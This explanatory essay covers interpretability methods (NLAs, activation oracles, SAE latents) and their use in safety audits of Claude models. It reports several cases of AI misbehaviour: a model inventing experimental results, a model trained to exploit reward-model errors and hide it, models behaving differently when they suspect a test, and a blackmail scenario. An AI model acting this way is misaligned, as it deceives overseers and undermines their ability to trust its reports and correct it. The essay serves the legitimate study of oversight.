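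Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying a conversation and describing it. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two details changed. A judge then had to find the true one. A score of 0% means the judge did as well as it does with an unrelated explanation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. A language model acting as judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B when given the right explanation, and between 92% and 100% when given the conversation itself. Telling which conversation an account came from was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

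A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it does not explain why the explanations failed. For Qwen, a reconstructor trained with a different model's verbalizer was no worse at picking out the true accounts than the verbalizer's own reconstructor. For Gemma, the verbalizer's own reconstructor was better at this, but still did poorly.

These explanations are good names with some descriptive value, by the standards used for latents. They help a reader recognise the general situation, but they often don't convey the details that distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

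### Better rewards for explanations

A true and informative statement can also earn no reward. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. "It is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the statement doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for including it.

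Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the blur. If the copy looks like something between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as right. In three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the explanations remained about as useful for answering questions. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted because this reward doesn't depend on whether the text supports them either.

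Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly by having Claude check the explanations. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. One passage announced an event with Cornell gift cards as the prize and recognition for students of Korean. The normal NLA's explanation contained false links to Berkeley and to Loyola University in Chicago, while the explanation from the NLA rewarded for truth throughout training mentioned a "likely university setting". An explanation can avoid errors by saying very little, just as an overly broad label can cover every passage that activates a latent. When they used the reward only in a short final phase, the claims became much more accurate with little extra vagueness.

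### How many bits a paragraph can carry

A rough calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows how surprising an FVE of 0.70 would be if activations were arbitrary. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers. Suppose that each were an independent draw from the same bell curve, known as a Gaussian distribution. Information theory gives the smallest number of bits needed to convey d such numbers at a given FVE:

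bits = (d / 2) × log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

For 3,584 numbers and an FVE of 0.70, this is 1,792 × 1.74, or about 3,100 bits.

The NLA for this model writes explanations of at most 150 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000. Each token can carry at most log₂(152,000), or 17.2 bits, so a whole explanation can carry at most about 2,600 bits. Reaching that limit would require the verbalizer to use every possible sequence of tokens equally often, including gibberish. If readable English carries about 4 bits per token, an explanation carries closer to 600 bits. For arbitrary vectors, 2,600 bits would allow an FVE of at most 0.63, and 600 bits would allow only about 0.21.

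Real activations must therefore be far more predictable than arbitrary vectors. Many of their numbers rise and fall together, and the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a few facts about the text can determine much of the activation. The 12 tokens in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment carry at most about 210 bits. To reach the same FVE of 0.64 on arbitrary vectors with as many dimensions as Qwen3-8B's activations, a text would need to carry about 3,000 bits.

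This is another reason the number of possible directions is not the main obstacle to describing them. An NLA has to distinguish only the activations that real texts produce, and those depend entirely on the model's weights and the text so far. But this dependence also makes a high FVE less impressive, because the verbalizer can raise the score by quoting the source, which tells a reader nothing new. One experimental NLA, which received the activations for 12 tokens in a row, repeated an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with about 3 for the normal version.

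A high FVE also doesn't show that an explanation includes the things that matter most. A feature responsible for 0.1% of the variance adds at most 0.001 to the score, however much it affects the model's behaviour. In one of Denamganaï's experiments, a linear classifier could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. This information is easy to put into words ("the hint caused the answer"), but including it may have done little to raise the score.

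### Describing a single direction

An NLA can also take the direction of an SAE latent in place of a whole activation. Lin and Chanin (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 27B in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog. For some latents, the NLA's explanation fitted the passages that activated the latent most, and sometimes it also matched the label from ordinary automated interpretability. Lin and Chanin call the test very unscientific and say they have no idea why it works when it does.

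If this method proves reliable, researchers could describe a direction without starting from a handful of passages. Someone looking only at the passages might label *yukuri-yukuri* "green", while a verbalizer could in principle detect something else in the direction. But the verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries of texts, so it may tend toward similar labels.

The reverse procedure worked badly. When Lin and Chanin gave the reconstructor a latent's label, the resulting vector almost always had very low similarity to the latent's direction. This may be due more to the procedure than to the labels, because the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations from several paragraphs. Given "bridges", it presumably returns something like the complete activation for a text about bridges, including all the text's other features. Subtracting the reconstruction for a neutral label might isolate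 the part for bridges, much as the researchers isolated the difference between "rabbit" and "mouse".

### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation instead of writing a general explanation. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who named the method, trained oracles on activations about which they could already answer some questions. In a typical training example, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to mention the paradoxes.

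Questions are useful when researchers know what they are looking for, but they can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers further to answer questions, turning them into oracles, and found that small changes in a question's wording shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation of why a brand name was easy to remember. The extra training worked better on a verbalizer than on an untrained copy of the model, but training a model to reproduce the tokens before an activation was often about as good a preparation and took less compute.

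In Denamganaï's test with true and false accounts, the judge scored 19% when given an oracle's answer to a general question, about as poor as its score with NLA explanations. A more specific question might have helped, but the oracle was not given the accounts it was supposed to distinguish.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. NLA explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. An investigator could have asked an oracle about this, but only after thinking of the possibility. The need to ask a question is a more serious limitation for concepts that people lack, because nobody can ask about a concept they can neither name nor describe.

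### Paragraphs and the old objections to definitions

Paragraphs avoid many of the objections to definitions because they don't have to be exact. "Cover with paint" fails as a definition of the verb "paint" because of a few exceptions, but an NLA explanation can miss part of an activation and still be useful. At an FVE of 0.70, the error is still large, typically √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average one. More training has so far kept reducing this error, so there is no reason to think that all of it is impossible to describe in words.

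Quine's question about meaning and general knowledge applies here too. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can add details that usually accompany a subject even if the activation does not represent them, and these additions can help the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations, removing true ones harmed reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Related false claims can still indicate the topic, as when a wrong chronicle of Korean history shows that the text is about Korean history.

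NLAs improve on Markerese, the marker language that Lewis criticised as mere translation, because the reconstructor maps the words back to the model's internal states. But a person reading an explanation doesn't have the mapping that the reconstructor learned, and has to rely on what the words normally mean.

The method may work least well for concepts that people don't have. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write about familiar things, and the style penalty keeps it from moving far from that. Given an activation that contains one of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts, the verbalizer might fluently describe a familiar concept that often occurs alongside the unfamiliar one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that a model can use it but not express it in language.

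These descriptions do not have to be built from atoms of meaning. The verbalizer can use any word, name or quotation, and nobody breaks its words down further. Its successes are therefore evidence that finite texts can convey a good part of an activation, but not that such texts can be built from atoms.

Researchers could test the second claim by restricting the verbalizer to Wierzbicka's 65 primes. One prime carries at most about 6 bits, so a text would need about 430 primes to match the capacity of 150 ordinary tokens. But an arbitrary code, with "BIG BEFORE NOT" standing for Korean history, would work as well for the reconstructor as a real explication. The experiment would therefore also need human readers who had never seen the source texts to work out what each one was about from the primes alone.

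## What safety audits can and cannot rest on feature descriptions

How accurate a description has to be depends on what an overseer uses it for. An *alarm* has to go off when a certain feature is active, so it needs a reliable detector but no description. In an *investigation*, researchers try to explain behaviour that someone has already noticed, and a description is good enough if it suggests a hypothesis they can test in other ways. An *assurance* that a model contains nothing dangerous requires descriptions that are both correct and complete.

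Anthropic used descriptions mainly for investigations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. The researchers read the labels of SAE latents and paragraphs from an early NLA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls this NLA an "activation oracle", although the NLA did not answer questions.

### English prompts and Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. One of the Russian replies went to a distressed user who had written about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. The word "vodka" does not seem to explain the choice of language, because the explanation for an earlier word, "next", already mentioned Russian, and a latent that promotes "Russia" and "Moscow" became active on that word too. The explanation for "sitting" mentioned broken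 English "likely translated from Russian".

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also searched the explanations from five conversations, one for each language. The language of the reply appeared persistently, long before the model started writing in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess each user's native language from small clues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description. The explanation seems very likely, but to prove that the data caused the problem, they would have to retrain the model without it.

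Here, the explanations only had to mention a familiar concept in an unexpected place, so they did not need to be accurate in detail. The strongest evidence then came from the training data.

### A tool result of 492

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some of the active latents had labels related to deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

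They computed an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, either directly or through other features. The graph showed that the model had computed the answer while processing the problem, before it used the tool. An "ends in 91" feature was active on the problem, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the reply, but the model's own calculation had more influence. Features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had answered.

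Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive but then recognised that its report was misleading. As a further check, the researchers had the model write the user's next message, and it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

So the label "deception" identified a relevant topic but initially suggested the wrong explanation. The paragraph for the token after "491" was similarly misleading. It referred to "a subtly wrong answer", but the answer was right, and only the claim that it came from the tool was wrong. Someone who read the paragraph without the conversation might have looked for an arithmetic error.

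### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in Opus 4.6, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore decided that its results were not good evidence about the model's alignment and gave no formal assessment.

To look for suspicions that the model did not mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from its responses in each conversation and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. On a sample of 186 explanations, it agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

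By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. Anthropic's summary of the research gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it the other way lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rates fell or stayed the same, though several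 of the differences were small enough to be noise.

One explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a conversation, so even rare errors matter. If 1% of explanations wrongly referred to a test, independently of one another, the method would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of conversations unrelated to testing. The real error rate per explanation must be much lower, since the method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic. But with so few sessions, the method could plausibly flag as many as 14% of such sessions, so a result just above 5% on one evaluation is weak evidence.

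Both of the flagged sessions were conversations about *designing* evaluations. The explanations apparently matched the topic, but they didn't show that the model thought it was being tested. The method also missed some cases in which the model suspected a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer conversations than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. Even the explanations for tokens next to such a remark did not reflect it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

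### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of a new model don't know what there is to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned for an earlier project. Anthropic had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 errors in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. The errors included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so.

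The auditor was an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, and finding the habits alone did not count as success.

| Training data the auditor could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% success, even with other interpretability tools | 12–15% success |
| Only the data from the first stage, including the invented documents | Searching worked well | No improvement |
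| All of it | Less successful than with the first-stage data alone | Improved |

The auditor did worse with more data because it tended to search the later training stages, while the invented documents were in the first. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models, so the list of labels would have lacked the one the auditor needed even if every label were correct.

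A success rate of 12–15% is a real improvement for investigations, where an auditor can try many times and check whatever it finds. It is far too low for an assurance. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive like this one. An auditor that finds such motives 15% of the time, and never reports one that doesn't exist, finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden motive is now

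(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46

So the clean report has hardly changed the chance of such a motive. If the auditor found 99% of such motives, the same report would reduce that chance to about 1%.

What an NLA reveals also depends on which layer it describes. The successful NLA described activations from just before the middle of the network. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's habits but not reward models. The NLA that the researchers evaluated for Opus 4.6 covers only one layer, also about two-thirds of the way through, so it could miss a similar motive.

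Even this benchmark was easy in one respect, because the model had learned its secret from English documents and words for it already existed. The experiment can't show how an NLA would describe a motive that no one had put into words.

### Labelled features in system cards

During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used some latents as alarms. The researchers listed concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated, used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for each one, and monitored these latents on a sample of training conversations. One group of latents for test awareness produced true positives in about one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, the model had to use an empty database or prove a false theorem. In most of them, the model openly mentioned that it might be in a test, so the labels were easy to check.

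The researchers also examined the latents whose activity changed most during training. Latents for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy, a desirable change since many of these tests involve unsupported claims. Anthropic found no particularly concerning patterns. But the card gives examples of "the more notable and interpretable features", and if nobody can interpret a latent, even a large change in it can't look particularly concerning.

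*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, lists alarming-sounding labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" might be active when a model reads a crime novel as well as when it is hiding something. The researchers selected latents by a measure of causal importance, which helps to show that a latent affects the output but does not establish what its label means.

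More recent audits rely more on paragraphs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an investigator based on Claude that used an NLA to read conversations and look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

In one conversation, an early version of the model rewrote a browser game's computer opponent and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA explanations described the report as inventing an experiment. The conversation alone proves that the result was made up, so the explanations matter only as evidence for the further claim that the model *knew* this.

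Another conversation simulated many months of emotional support for a lonely user. The model behaved well, and nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the explanations repeatedly described the conversation as a scoring exercise. The explanations are harder to check in this case, but there is some support for them: much later, the model briefly considered whether the conversation was a role-play or a test.

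Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment. But the investigator mainly read conversations that other monitoring had flagged because of the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable way to investigate known problems, but it provides little evidence about conversations in which nothing looked wrong.

### What changes when a feature has no name

A latent can work as an alarm even if nobody knows what it represents. If latent 31,507 is active before most acts of sabotage and almost never otherwise, an overseer can stop the model whenever that latent is active. The latents that predicted Alzheimer's disease were useful in the same way before anyone connected them with the length of DNA fragments. The overseer does need examples of sabotage to test the alarm on, and the rate of false alarms has to be very low because sabotage is rare.

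The lack of a name matters more when someone chooses which latents to monitor. Anthropic's method for Opus 4.6 started with a list of concepts, so it could not find a danger that nobody had listed. An alert from an unnamed latent is also less useful, because it doesn't indicate what to look for.

In an investigation, the main risk is that a labelling model chooses the nearest familiar word. Suppose a model has a feature that is active when nobody in a conversation can check a claim. It activates on passages about private memories, lost documents and rumours, so the labeller calls it "uncertainty". That label would correctly predict many of the passages that activate the feature. But an investigator who wants to know why the model invents facts might ignore the feature, since uncertainty sounds harmless and even desirable. The accurate description, "nobody here can check this", would have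 suggested that the model invents facts when it can't be caught.

This invented example is a mild case, because a short English phrase describes the feature. Researchers could discover the mistake by testing passages that fit only one of the two descriptions, such as an uncertain claim that anyone could look up. Even if they couldn't think of the right description, these tests might show that "uncertainty" was wrong. An investigator would then be better off with the label "unknown, often active with uncertain claims" than with a confident wrong one.

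A safety assurance can fail because of a single feature that lacks an adequate description. If 99.9% of the labels in a dictionary of 34 million latents were correct, 34,000 would still be wrong, and even a dictionary that large leaves out part of each activation. Paragraphs that describe whole activations also have gaps and errors, and they take a lot of compute to produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation at one layer would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation.

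To avoid describing everything in a model, an overseer could remove whatever lacks a good description and check that the model behaves as before. If it does, the undescribed part seems not to matter in the situations tested, but a safety assurance is supposed to cover untested situations too.

### Beliefs and goals instead of lists of concepts

The coding sessions about evaluation design show that knowing only which concepts are active can be misleading. Chalmers argues that overseers need to know a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough. A system that represents members of some group being denied loans might believe that this often happens or have it as a goal.

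Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a long-term project to record a system's most important attitudes over time. In a simple example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An overseer could learn much more from this log than from the labels "queen" and "winning".

Such a log is difficult to produce. A system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q, so a complete log would be infinite. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are currently active, or the most significant ones. That works for investigations, but an assurance would also have to cover attitudes that are stored in the network's weights and not active during the audit. People have such attitudes too, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which they still hold when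 they are asleep.

Finding out which concepts belong together is also difficult. There are far too many propositions for each to have its own latent. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that detects names and countries separately, then uses a further test to match each name with a country. From a description of a small invented world, it can recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers have to choose the kinds of facts in advance, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend such methods from beliefs to goals.

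We also lack a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, and some philosophers deny that AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers replies that overseers can use a less demanding notion, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This seems a good answer for safety purposes, because an overseer needs to predict what a system will do whether or not it has a mind.

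NLAs appeared after Chalmers wrote the paper, and their output is closer to a thought log than a list of latents is. In the blackmail scenario, one explanation was "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which expresses an attitude to a whole proposition. But a language model writes these explanations, and it can write "the model suspects" when the activation only represents the topic of suspicion, so the grammar of an explanation is not evidence that the model has the attitude.

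The words for these distinctions are simple, and all are on Wierzbicka's list of primes. NOT separates "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans", and WANT and THINK separate a goal from a belief. Finding out which of them applies to the model is the hard part. The rest of the proposition may be less simple. Chalmers accepts that some of a system's propositions may have no expression in our language, and suggests that a log might need new notation for them, which might still capture them only imperfectly.

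### Checks that bypass words

Researchers can test some claims about a feature without first describing it:

| Check | What people have to supply | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples sorted into two groups | Whether the activations contain information that separates the groups | Whether the model uses that information |
| Example set | Passages that activate the feature, and near misses | Whether people can learn to recognise the feature | What the examples have in common |
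| Steering | A direction | Whether changing the activation changes behaviour | Why the behaviour changes |

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Chalmers describes a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe detected a white piece where there had been a black one, the network made moves that suited the changed board. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because the network's moves depended on the information.

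Probes take so little compute that they can be run on far more text than an NLA can cover. People can train a probe for a feature they have no word for, but they must be able to label the training examples correctly, which is easy for the squares of a board and hard for a model's goals.

A set of examples can help people learn to recognize a feature. An audit team could study passages that activate an unnamed latent, much as chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, and then try to predict its activity on new passages. If several reviewers succeeded, they could watch for the feature before anyone found a good description of it.

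Steering can show whether a feature matters even if nobody can recognise it. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four directions related to test awareness by taking the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation. The researchers then suppressed each direction in turn and, as a control, did the same with directions from pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

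Suppressing the direction for "testing, not conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The model became more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Suppressing the other three directions had much smaller effects, although two of them were labelled "evaluation awareness". Directions with similar descriptions can therefore affect a model quite differently, so a label can't replace the experiment. In three other tests, including the blackmail scenario, misaligned behaviour stayed close to zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

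Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. The model may behave better when it detects a possible test, in which case ordinary evaluations make it look safer than it is. Or checking for tests may be one of the ways it recognises attempts at misuse, including those by real users. In that case, suppressing the direction would remove a useful defence, and the model's ordinary behaviour could be as good as the evaluations suggest. Steering alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same increase.
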